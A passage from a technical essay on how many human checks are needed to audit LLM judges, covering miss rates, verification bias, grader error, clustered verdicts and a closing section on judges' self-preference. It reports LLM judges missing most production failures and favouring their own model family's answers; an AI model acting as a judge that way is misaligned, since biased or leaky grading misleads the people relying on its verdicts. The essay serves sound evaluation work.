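which is 1.54 in the same example. Kaur expresses both results in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. The table gives the paper's values for 520 trials, with the direction of the evidence added.

| Elevated rate, tested against half that rate | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.779 bits for the lower rate | 2.772 bits for the lower rate |
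| 0.5% | 1.882 bits for the lower rate | 0.879 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 0.375 bits for the lower rate | 0.625 bits for the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 0.038 bits for the lower rate | 0.963 bits for the higher rate |
| 0.001% | 0.004 bits for the lower rate | 0.996 bits for the higher rate |

When the elevated rate is below 0.133%, one failure is stronger evidence than 520 checks with no failures. Kaur calls this threshold the crossing rate. It falls as the sample grows, and is about 0.23% for 300 checks. At the rates that matter for grave misjudgments, a team should therefore revise its view more after one failure than after none.

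Kaur finds that above the crossing rate of 0.133%, a clean sheet (no failures) is stronger evidence than a single failure, by a factor of 1.4 at 1%. But the two results can favour the same hypothesis. In 520 trials, an elevated rate of 1% would produce about five failures on average, and the lower rate of 0.5% would produce between two and three. A single failure is fewer than either rate predicts, so it also favours the lower one. Kaur acknowledges that this happens at all elevated rates above about 0.27%. A clean sheet outweighs a failure that points the other way only when the elevated rate is between 0.133% and 0.27%.

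The values also depend on the choice of hypotheses. In this table, one failure adds at most one bit because the elevated rate is only twice the acceptable one. If a team tests 0.1% against 0.02% instead, one error in 300 checks multiplies the odds by 3.9, while a clean audit still only lowers them to 0.79 times their previous value.

Kaur mainly argues that safety tests are informative about common failures, and that critics who dismiss them altogether go too far. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure, and 458 such trials make the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate ten times lower. An audit of a few hundred verdicts can therefore settle whether a judge makes grave misjudgments at a rate of 1%. For a rate of 0.1%, the same two standards require 2,995 and 4,602 trials, but the largest of the eight public test suites in the paper has only 2,100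 items.

Comparing two systems' error rates is harder than putting an upper limit on one. In Kaur's simulations, detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power took about 3,700 trials for each system. To show that a new judge makes half as many grave misjudgments as the old one, a team would need an audit of that size for each judge.

### How serious errors set the tolerable rate

The examples so far have used a limit of 0.1%, but the limit should depend on how much harm an error can do. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) tested five language models on 100 orthodontics questions. They sorted the errors by severity because, they argue, a plain error rate gives an invented citation the same weight as an invented treatment protocol, although a clinician who acts on the protocol may harm a patient.

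The protocol for *A prospective single-masked, non-inferiority, parallel-group randomized controlled trial* sets responses to errors according to their severity. The trial tests a ChatGPT-based chatbot that helps patients prepare for a colonoscopy, and clinicians review a random 10% of its sessions every week. A single critical error, such as a dangerous dosing interval, suspends the affected module. Major errors lead to an investigation if they occur in 1% or more of the audited sessions, and minor errors lead to revisions if they exceed 5% in two consecutive reviews.

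Suspending the module after a single critical error does not make up for a small sample, because the rule applies only to errors that the clinicians see. If one session in a given week contains dangerous advice, the 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing it. Even with ten such sessions, there is a 35% chance that none enters the sample.

An expected-loss calculation can connect the cost of an error to the size of the audit. The expected loss per verdict is the error rate multiplied by the cost of one error, so

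tolerable rate = acceptable loss per verdict / cost of one error

Suppose a team accepts an average loss of 10 cents per verdict, or $10,000 over 100,000 verdicts. It pays its graders $60 an hour, which is $3 for a three-minute check.

| Cost of one error | Tolerable rate | Clean checks needed | Cost of the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1% | 299 | about $900 |
| $100 | 0.1% | 2,995 | about $9,000 |
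| $1,000 | 0.01% | 29,956 | about $90,000 |

In the last row, the team would spend $90,000 to show that its losses stay below $10,000. For a single batch, that money would be better spent on a better judge or a second safeguard. The audit makes more sense if the same judge will grade ten million answers of the same kind. The acceptable loss is then $1 million, but the audit costs the same because the number of checks depends on the error rate, not on the number of verdicts. The result holds only while the judge and the material stay the same.

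Kaur uses the losses from errors differently, to decide how strong the evidence has to be. Let L be the loss from accepting an unsafe system divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. To minimise expected loss, a decision maker should accept the system only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1/L. If accepting an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as a delay and the odds start even, the likelihood ratio has to fall to 0.01. That takes 915 clean trials when testing an error rate of 1% against 0.5%, 9,204 for 0.1% against 0.05%, and 92,097 for 0.01% against 0.005%.

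These numbers depend heavily on the starting odds. If the team already considers the judge ten times more likely to be acceptable than not, it needs only a tenfold reduction, and the required number falls from 9,204 to 4,602.

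## Why the miss rate needs far more checks than the overall error rate

The sample sizes so far are for estimating the share of all verdicts that are grave misjudgments, which can be low simply because bad outputs are rare. The miss rate is the share of truly bad outputs that the judge passes, so it measures how well the judge works as a safeguard. Since the judge can miss only bad outputs, the sample size for the miss rate is the number of bad outputs in the audit.

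If 1% of outputs are bad, 300 random checks include about three bad ones. If the judge catches all three, the zero-error bound with n = 3 gives an upper bound on the miss rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. The same 300 checks measure an overall error rate of 5% to within about 2.5 percentage points.

| Bad outputs in the audit, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate | Random checks if 10% are bad | If 1% are bad | If 0.2% are bad |
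|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 30 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 26% | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 29 | 9.8% | 290 | 2,900 | 14,500 |
| 59 | 5.0% | 590 | 5,900 | 29,500 |

The last column matches the running example, in which 200 of 100,000 answers are dangerous. With 300 random checks, there is a 55% chance that none of the checked answers is dangerous, and in that case the audit provides no information about the miss rate.

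The numbers of random checks are averages, so with 5,900 checks and 1% bad outputs, the team has only about an even chance of drawing at least 59 bad ones. It needs about 7,200 checks for a 95% chance. To allow one miss and still bound the miss rate at 5%, the team needs 93 bad outputs, which takes about 9,300 random checks on average.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they estimate a test's sensitivity, the share of sick people it detects, which is one minus the miss rate. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* gives Buderer's formula for the number of people to test:

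n = 1.96² × S × (1 − S) / (L² × prevalence)

S is the expected sensitivity and L is the margin of error. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 points, Buderer's formula gives a sample of about 138 sick people. Finding that many means testing about 1,380 people if 10% are sick and 13,800 if 1% are. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, which covers tests for an enzyme deficiency, sets a slightly higher minimum of 158 cases for the same precision. With S = 1, the formula gives a sample size of zero, so it can't be used for a judge that the team expects to miss nothing.

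### Three questions and the base rate

Every verdict falls into one of four cells, depending on the judge's decision and whether the output is truly bad. The next table shows a hypothetical judge that misses 20% of bad outputs and wrongly fails, or flags, 4% of good ones (its false-alarm rate). The base rate, the share of outputs that are bad, is 1%.

| | Judge passes | Judge flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
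| Bad outputs | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Good outputs | 95,040 | 3,960 | 99,000 |
| Total | 95,240 | 4,760 | 100,000 |

The overall error rate is (200 + 3,960)/100,000, or 4.2%, and tells the team how often the judge is wrong. The miss rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, and tells it how many bad outputs get through. Someone who uses the passed outputs will want to know how many of those are bad, which is 200/95,240, or 0.21%. With base rate b, miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, the general formulas are

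overall error rate = b × m + (1 − b) × f

share of bad outputs among passed ones = b × m / (b × m + (1 − b) × (1 − f))

If the judge stays the same and only the base rate changes, the results are as follows.

| Base rate | Miss rate | Overall error rate | Bad among passed | Bad among flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% | 4.0% | 0.02% | 2% |
| 1% | 20% | 4.2% | 0.21% | 17% |
| 10% | 20% | 5.6% | 2.3% | 69% |
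| 50% | 20% | 12% | 17% | 95% |

When bad outputs are rare, the overall error rate consists almost entirely of false alarms.

*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) had language models judge whether answers to human rights questions were compatible with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and compared the verdicts with expert labels. In one set-up, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the experts on 11% of answers and the Qatari model Fanar on 15%. But GPT-4o-mini missed 10% of the violations (112 of 1,098), while Fanar missed 74% (318 of 428). Fanar's safety filter blocked many requests, so the two judges did not grade quite the same answers.

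About a fifth of the answers that Fanar judged were violations. If only 1% had been violations, and both judges had kept the same miss and false-alarm rates, Fanar's overall error rate would have been 1.6% and GPT-4o-mini's would still have been 11%. A team that chose the judge with the lower overall error rate would then have picked Fanar, even though it misses three in four violations.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (*Beyond Consensus*, 2025) found a similar pattern in 14 models that judged LLM-written feedback on students' faulty programs. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than a quarter of the invalid feedback. Since only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge with exactly these rates would be right about 91% of the time, and one that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted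 only 83.8% of the valid feedback, so it would be right about 82% of the time.

In the same study, human annotation of all the feedback from five of the models took an estimated 200 hours. Of the 5,062 items, 330 were invalid, so finding each invalid item took about 36 minutes on average, although grading a single item took less than three.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends scoring judges by the average of the share of bad outputs they catch and the share of good outputs they pass. This average, called balanced accuracy, does not depend on how common bad outputs are. The paper compares two judges on 1,000 items with 83 violations. The first missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms, and the second missed 36 and raised 69. The second has the higher overall accuracy, 90% against 85%, but the first has the higher balanced accuracy, 81% against 75%.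 Balanced accuracy is useful for choosing between judges, but it does not reduce the number of checks needed, because half of it still depends on the few bad outputs in the sample. It also gives misses and false alarms equal weight, so a team worried about grave misjudgments should report the miss rate separately.

### Checking only what the judge has flagged

A team can't measure the miss rate by checking only flagged outputs, though it may prefer to do so because most random checks fall on good outputs. For the judge with a 20% miss rate, people would check 4,760 flagged outputs and find 800 bad ones, which would tell them that 17% of the flags are right. They would not see the 200 bad outputs the judge passed, and their results would be the same whether there were none or 20,000.

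Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA level is above a threshold, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, verifying only positive results makes a test's sensitivity look too high and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears, look too low. The distortion is as large as it can be in the LLM judge example because people saw only flagged outputs, 800 bad and 3,960 good. The miss rate therefore appears to be zero and the false-alarm rate appears to be 100%.

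The bias is smaller but still present when people check some of the passed outputs and pool them with the flagged ones. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes it as arising whenever positive results are more likely to be verified than negative ones. The usual correction is to weight each checked output by the number of outputs it represents. If people check all the flagged outputs and a random 300 of the 95,240 passed ones, each of the 300 represents about 317 passed outputs.

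| Misses found in 300 passed outputs | Chance of this result | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 0% |
| 1 | 34% | 28% |
| 2 | 11% | 44% |

The true miss rate is 20%, but no possible result is close to it. If people find no misses, up to 950 could remain among the passed outputs, so the upper bound on the miss rate is 54%. The simulation study with the PSA example also found the standard corrections inadequate when there are few false negatives.

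Using several judges and checking everything that any of them flags reduces the number of missed errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared ways of selecting papers for a literature review. A later run with GPT-5.4 kept 13 records that none of the four original workflows had put forward. Eleven were clearly irrelevant, but two may have belonged in the review. If they did, the usual recall calculation could not have shown that all four workflows had missed them.

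### A production system that missed most failures

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) avoided this bias in *Catching One in Five* by having people read every conversation in a batch. They studied an assistant that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A test program generated the conversations, each with five to nine customer messages. An LLM judge scored them, and a separate automatic gate gave the pass or fail verdict that could block a release.

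| Conversations read | What reviewers confirmed | Caught automatically | 95% interval, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 9 recurring problems | 2 (22%) | 6% to 55% |
| 100, including those 31 | 23 distinct defects | 0 | 0% to 14% |
| 160, after fixes | 85 of 147 suspected problems | no separate rate | none |

The catch rate for recurring problems, pooled over batches, was about 18%, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a rough guide. The system did best on faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language. It mostly missed faults that depend on earlier messages, such as an item in the cart that the customer never ordered, or an order that doesn't go through after the customer has confirmed it.

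These figures describe the whole checking system, but the LLM judge itself detected much more. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the cart or the order confirmation. The scoring form had no category for such faults, so 113 ended up under "brand voice". The gate did not use the scores anyway. It checked only for crashes, missing replies and violations of a few fixed rules, and it failed none of the 220 conversations.

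The paper attributes the two catches in the first row to the gate, but the gate failed none of the 100 conversations that include those 31. The catches probably came from the judge's scores, which went into a separate log. If so, the 22% and the 0% measure different parts of the system.

The study also counts problems and defects instead of bad conversations, so 18% is not the share of bad conversations caught. The test program favoured complicated orders, so the catch rate on ordinary traffic may be higher. Even so, the two intervals rule out a reliable safeguard, because the system could have caught at most about half of the recurring problems in the first batch and a seventh of the defects in the second.

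### When false alarms bury the real failures

A low miss rate is little use if reviewers can't find the real failures among the flags. Suppose one output in 10,000 is bad, and the judge catches every bad one but also flags 1% of the good ones. Among 100,000 verdicts, it flags 10 bad outputs and about 1,000 good ones. If each flag takes three minutes to review, it would take reviewers about 50 hours to find the 10 failures.

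Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, show how a test set can hide this problem. They tested how well language models detect made-up citations, using a set in which 54% of the citations were faulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 5% of the valid citations, and about 92% of its flags were right. If only 2% of citations were faulty, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for conference papers, only 16% of its flags would be right. The model also missed more than half of the faulty citations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed only 8% but wrongly flagged 16% of the valid ones, so only about 10% of its flags would be right at the same 2% rate.

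In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) describe this problem at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Its LLM judges had flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months. A second LLM re-examined the flags and failed to confirm 94% of them. People did not check all the flags, so this figure measures disagreement between two models. The team then used fixed rules and human review to audit the 4,002 flags that 21 of the judges had raised on 2,482 artificial test cases. Only 24 of those flags (0.6%) were right.

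The team responded by choosing a suitable model for each judge and rewriting the instructions so that only clear and serious faults counted. They also ran many of the judges several times, up to five, and flagged an output only if every run failed it. On the same test cases, flags fell to 88, of which 43 (49%) were right.

Requiring every run to agree can also raise the miss rate. If a judge notices a fault in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, all five runs will flag it only 59% of the time. Repeated runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual loss is probably smaller. Rohlfs and colleagues could not measure this loss on the test cases because they checked only the flagged ones. The number of correct flags rose from 24 to 43, so the first audit had missed at least 19 real failures that either the old judges had not flagged or the fixed rules had dismissed.

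As a safeguard, the team wrote 570 severe failures, and the revised judges caught all of them. But each judge was tested on only 12 to 79 of these failures, and all were deliberately obvious. The two-sided 95% interval allows a miss rate of up to 26.5% for the judge with 12 cases and up to 4.6% for the judge with 79. The team had earlier included random samples of real conversations in its test set but dropped them, partly because they contained too few true failures to affect the results.

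## How grader mistakes and related items weaken an audit

The bounds and sample sizes so far assume that the human reference labels are correct and the checked verdicts are independent. If graders overlook serious errors, or the verdicts come in related groups, 300 clean checks no longer show that the error rate is below 1%.

### Errors that graders overlook

Let s be the share of grave misjudgments that graders notice when they check them. A random check then reveals one with probability s × p instead of p. The usual calculation gives an upper bound on s × p, and dividing by s turns it into a bound on p:

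upper bound on p ≈ 3/(s × n)

If graders notice 80% of grave misjudgments, the bound after 300 clean checks rises from 1% to 1.25%.

| Share of grave misjudgments noticed | Upper bound after 300 clean checks | Clean checks needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 2,995 |
| 90% | 1.1% | 3,328 |
| 80% | 1.25% | 3,744 |
| 60% | 1.7% | 4,992 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 5,990 |

A team can estimate s by planting known grave misjudgments among the items. If graders notice 40 of 50, the estimate is 80%, but the true share could be as low as 68%. At 68%, the bound after 300 clean checks is about 1.5%. That bound holds with only 90% confidence, because each of the two bounds in the calculation has a 5% chance of being wrong.

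The planted errors should also be rare. Psychologists have found that people miss a target more often when it seldom appears. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate in a simulated baggage check rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 positive and 50 negative cases into a hospital's normal breast screening over nine months. Radiologists, though experts, also missed a much higher share of the cancers there than when they reviewed the same 100 cases together.

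Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report them, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. In some earlier studies they cite, miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40%. In a spot check, the same increase would raise the bound after 300 clean checks from 1.1% to 1.4–1.7%.

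These experiments used images, letters and shapes, so the effect on people who grade text may differ. The shift was also larger when people learned after each item whether they had been right, and graders in an audit usually don't get that feedback. Caruso and colleagues cite sorting tasks without such feedback in which people instead widened a category as its members became rare. Graders might therefore raise more false alarms instead of missing more errors, and a team would have to test its own graders to find out.

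### False alarms and the second expert

If the true rate of grave misjudgments is 0.1% and graders wrongly mark 1% of sound verdicts as grave misjudgments, 3,000 checks will include about 3 real errors and 30 false alarms. A team that counted all 33 as real would estimate a rate of 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. With the same graders, even a perfect judge would have a 95% chance of failing a 300-check test that allows no errors, because a single false alarm is enough to fail it.

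A second expert therefore has to decide whether each hit is a real error. At three minutes each, 33 hits take less than two hours, compared with 150 hours for the audit.

When an expert reviews only the verdicts that the first grader marked as errors, any errors the grader overlooked remain among the 2,967 unmarked verdicts. The same problem arises when people check only the outputs that a judge has flagged. Expert review can also make the audit miss more errors, because the expert may reject a real one. If the first grader notices 80% of grave misjudgments and the expert confirms 80% of those, the audit catches only 64%. The bound after 300 clean checks is then about 1.6%.

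To find overlooked errors, a second person has to read the unmarked verdicts too. Two graders who each notice 80% of errors and make independent mistakes would together notice 96%, which lowers the bound to 1.04%. But if the second grader spent the same time on 300 new verdicts, the bound for 600 clean checks would be 0.62%, even with 20% of the errors overlooked. Once a team has a good estimate of s, new verdicts are the better use of its time.

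The calculation for two graders also assumes that they miss different errors. Adding language models as extra readers may help little because they can miss the same errors. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 LLM judges made such similar mistakes on three language tasks that they counted as only about two independent votes.

### What agreement between graders reveals

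Published studies more often report how well graders agree than how many errors they notice. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), a study of same-family preference, three language researchers compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. For each pair, they chose the better answer or declared a tie. The study excluded one researcher under criteria set in advance. That researcher had reported high confidence almost throughout and written no notes, and their kappa with the other two was only about 0.14 to 0.18.

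The remaining two agreed on 266 pairs, or 66.5%, with a kappa of 0.48. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 35%, close to the one third expected when people use three labels equally often. The moderate kappa therefore reflects real disagreement on a third of the pairs. If every pair has one right label, at least one of the two was wrong on each disputed pair. Their average error rate was therefore at least 17%, more than three times the 5% rate of the hypothetical judges A, B and C.

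Some pairs may have no single right label, and Li, Yu and Li point out that variation among human labels is not always noise. How an audit treats disputed pairs makes a large difference to the agreement it measures. The LLM panel in *Who Judges Matters* matched the human label on 57.1% of the 266 agreed pairs. Counting the 134 disputed pairs as ties lowers the figure to 38.0%.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, another study of judges' bias towards their own models, had three trained raters score each of 5,364 answers on six qualities. They report Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters:

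α = 1 − D_o/D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. The average alpha was only 0.28, but the raters were right 91% of the time on a random sample of 210 answers that more experienced annotators had also scored.

| Quality | All three raters agree | Alpha | Accuracy against the experts | Correlation with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 67% | 0.47 | 87% | 0.47 |
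| Helpfulness | 68% | 0.47 | 84% | 0.56 |
| Faithfulness | 83% | 0.15 | 92% | 0.21 |
| Conciseness | 88% | 0.15 | 95% | 0.12 |

The raters agreed more often on conciseness than on completeness, but their alpha for conciseness was much lower. Alpha can be low even when accuracy is high if most labels are alike. Suppose two graders each mark 15 of 300 verdicts as bad, but only 3 of these are the same verdicts. They agree on 276 verdicts, or 92%. Chance alone would give 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.16. Accuracy can also be high, since even a grader who marks no verdicts as bad is right about most of them.

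Spiliopoulou and colleagues report the raw agreement because measures such as alpha are known to be unreliable when labels are this uneven. That is a reasonable defence of their average scores. In a search for rare errors, however, the low alpha is a useful warning that graders rarely flag the same items. In the example with 300 verdicts, when one grader marks a verdict as bad, the other agrees only one time in five.

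The 91% is also lenient, because a rating counted as correct if it fell anywhere between the lowest and highest of three experts' scores for that answer. The raters were over 97% accurate on attention checks, but those had obvious faults, such as scrambled word order or an answer to a different question. Neither figure measures how many subtle, serious errors the raters would notice.

### Correcting for known human error rates

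If a team knows how often its graders make mistakes, it can correct the observed error rate. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive the correction in an appendix. They write it for the share of correct answers, but it works the same way for grave misjudgments. Let q be the share of verdicts that graders mark as grave misjudgments, and f the share of sound verdicts that they mark wrongly. Then

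q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for the true rate gives

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

For graders who notice 80% of errors and wrongly mark 1% of sound verdicts, the observed shares are as follows.

| True error rate | Share that graders mark |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8.9% |
| 5% | 4.95% |
| 1% | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 1.08% |
| 0% | 1.0% |

At a true error rate of 5%, the graders' misses and false alarms almost cancel out, so the same graders can estimate the rate of a common error well but overstate the rate of a rare one elevenfold.

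The correction removes this bias on average but increases the random error. Choi and colleagues show that the variance grows by a factor of 1/(s − f)², which is 1.6 here. For a true rate of 0.1% and 3,000 checks, the standard error of the corrected rate is 0.24 percentage points, more than twice the rate itself. If graders mark 28 verdicts as wrong instead of the expected 32, the corrected rate is negative. Even a small mistake in f, such as using 0.9% instead of 1%, would raise the corrected rate from 0.1% to 0.23%.

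The team has to estimate s and f from items whose true labels experts have settled, and more audit checks do not make these estimates more certain. The correction therefore suits common errors, but for rare ones it is better to adjudicate the hits and measure s with planted errors.

Human graders' mistakes also distort the judge's measured miss rate. Suppose 1% of outputs are bad and the judge is perfect, while the graders notice 80% of bad outputs and wrongly mark 1% of good ones as bad. They label 1.79% of all outputs as bad, including 0.99% that are actually good. The judge correctly passes those good outputs, so it appears to miss 55% of bad outputs (0.99/1.79).

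Choi and colleagues can correct this too, but only by assuming that the judge and the human make mistakes independently among outputs with the same true label. For example, the human must be as likely to miss a bad output that the judge passed as one that the judge caught. This assumption may fail because a persuasive but dangerous answer could easily deceive both.

Suppose the judge and the human each miss 20 of 100 bad outputs, including 12 that both miss. The human then overlooks 20% of all bad outputs but 60% of those the judge passed. The grave misjudgments in the audit are bad outputs that the judge passed, so s, the share of them the human catches, is 40% instead of 80%. The bound after 300 clean checks becomes 2.5% instead of 1.25%. To measure s, a team should therefore plant bad outputs that the judge has passed.

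*JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and models, drops the assumption of independence. It jointly estimates whether a label is correct and whether the graders share a persistent bias. Choi and colleagues conclude that a single human label per output is generally not enough to recover the true rate without any information about the graders' reliability. The audit team then needs repeated labels, adjudication or further assumptions. Choi and colleagues did not test the correction on real human labels, because their experiments used multiple-choice questions with known answers.

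### Verdicts from the same conversation

Suppose the 300 checked verdicts come from 60 conversations with five verdicts each. This saves time because the grader only has to read each conversation once to check all five. But a judge that misunderstands a conversation may get several of its verdicts wrong, so five verdicts from one conversation provide less information than one verdict from each of five conversations.

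The intraclass correlation r measures how similar the verdicts within a conversation are. It is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between conversations. At r = 0, errors within a conversation are unrelated, and at r = 1, its verdicts are all right or all wrong. With m verdicts per conversation,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

effective sample size = n / design effect

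For m = 5 and r = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 300 verdicts are worth about 100 independent ones. The upper bound after a clean audit rises from 1% to about 3%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the design effect to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. The design effect is the actual variance of an estimate divided by its variance under simple random sampling. Confidence intervals widen by its square root, here a factor of 1.7. If the conversations differ in length, the average length is a reasonable value for m.

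Even a modest correlation within groups greatly reduces the effective sample size when the groups are large. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 responses to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the design effect was 5.90 and the 2,400 responses gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. Asking the same model about the same item again adds even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), the correlation between repeated ratings was 0.50 to 0.93, and ten ratings gave as much information as between one and two independent ones.

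Grouping can make a comparison more precise. In *Who Gets Named*, all models answered the same prompts, so differences between the prompts cancelled out when the models were compared.

A report also has to state what it counts. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 in total, and found 4 prompts with a response more harmful than a standard refusal. It did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can calculate the rate per prompt, about 1.2%, but not the rate per response, which is what users would experience.

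For rare errors, the effective sample size is only an approximation, because the chance of a clean audit depends on how the errors cluster, and different clustering patterns can produce the same correlation. Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the error rate varies between conversations according to a beta distribution.

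| Errors within each conversation of five verdicts | Correlation | Upper bound after 300 clean checks |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 | 0.99% |
| All five alike in a random half of the conversations, unrelated in the rest | 0.5 | 1.7% |
| Beta-binomial model | 0.5 | 2.2% |
| Always exactly three errors or none | about 0.5 | 2.9% |
| All five right or all five wrong | 1 | 4.9% |

The effective sample size of 100 gives a bound of 2.95%, close to the bound when errors always come in threes. This is nearly the worst case for a correlation of 0.5, so the approximation is cautious. The beta-binomial bound is lower only because it assumes a particular pattern of errors.

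An audit that finds no errors can't be used to estimate the correlation, because there are no errors to compare. Borrowing a value from another measurement is risky. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) examined 11,639 pairs of turns in 202 conversations and found that the dependence between turns varied radically with what was measured. One of its remedies is to resample whole conversations to see how much the result changes. This works for common errors, but if the audit found no errors, every resample would also have none.

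Drawing individual verdicts at random largely avoids the problem. If the 100,000 verdicts come from 20,000 conversations of five, a random 300 will include only about two pairs from the same conversation. The ordinary bound for the whole batch then holds however strongly errors cluster within conversations. The graders may have to read about 300 conversations instead of 60, so the team should weigh the extra reading time against the precision lost by sampling whole conversations.

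### Which verdicts the bound covers

Even with perfect graders and independent draws, the bound applies only to the mix of inputs sampled. Kaur shows that a clean result on one mix places no limit on the error rate for another unless an assumption links the two. All the errors could occur on a kind of input that is almost absent from the test but common in use.

If a team knows how much of the new material its audit did not cover, it can still calculate a bound. Let w be the share of new items of a kind that the sample excluded. In the worst case, the judge is wrong on all of them, so

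upper bound = (1 − w) × 0.99% + w × 100%

If 2% of the new answers were in languages other than English (w = 2%), 300 clean checks of English answers could support only a weaker bound of about 3%.

Test sets can differ considerably from real use. Kaur compared the prompts in two well-known safety tests with 9,089 requests from real users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real requests, by two measures of text similarity. But most of the real requests came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how well the tests represent deliberate attacks.

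The bound also holds only for the model version and prompt that the team audited. For example, MagicSchool's revised judges raised only a small fraction of the old judges' flags on the same test cases, so an audit of the old judges would have revealed little about the new ones.

After such a change, the team can have the new judge grade the same 300 answers and compare its verdicts with the existing human labels. This requires no new human grading as long as people graded the answers themselves. But if the team used those labels to improve the prompt, the judge may do better on these 300 answers than on others, so the team needs a fresh random sample.

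## How self-preference is defined and how large it is

Suppose an LLM judge compares pairs of answers, one from its own model family and one from another developer, and picks its own family's answer 58% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show that the judge is biased, because its family's answers may be better. If they are better in 58% of the pairs, a perfect judge would also pick them 58% of the time. If they are better in only 50%, the judge favours its family by 8 percentage points, and if they are better in 65%, it underrates its family by 7.

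Self-preference is the part of a judge's preference for its own answers that their quality does not explain. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines it as rating one's own outputs above texts that human annotators consider equally good. Same-family preference is the same tilt towards other models from the judge's family. The simplest measure is a subtraction:

self-preference = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer − share in which that answer is better

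*Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the second share from a "gold judge", a grader that it treats as unbiased and checks in a human study. In an inconclusive 2023 comparison by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The judges also favoured some other models, and a controlled experiment was difficult because rewriting an answer in another model's style can change its quality.

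### Comparing the judge's scores with human scores

Spiliopoulou and colleagues use regression, which fits one formula to many scores and estimates the contribution of each term. Slightly simplified, their formula is

judge's score = a + b × human score + g × own + f × family + error

Here *own* is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and *family* is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote it. The slope b measures how closely the judge's scores follow the human scores, g is the self-preference, and f is the same-family preference. Each judge has its own constant a, so a judge that gives every model high scores does not look biased.

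In the paper's illustration, a is 0, b is 0.8 and g is 0.25. If people give two answers a score of 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.40 to the other model's answer and 0.65 to its own. This preference may not be visible from the judge's scores alone. If people rate the judge's own answers at 0.3 on average and the other model's at 0.6, the judge gives them 0.49 and 0.48 and appears impartial. If people's average ratings are instead 0.7 and 0.4, the judge gives 0.81 and 0.32, and self-preference accounts for only about half of the gap.

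Spiliopoulou and colleagues fitted the formula to nine models' answers to 596 prompts. The same nine models served as judges, and the human score was the average of three raters' scores. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, with 90% confidence intervals that excluded zero. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their quality warranted. Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. These effects were small, but the models' average scores were also close together, mostly between 0.90 and 1.0. Self-preference was about as large as the 0.02 gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

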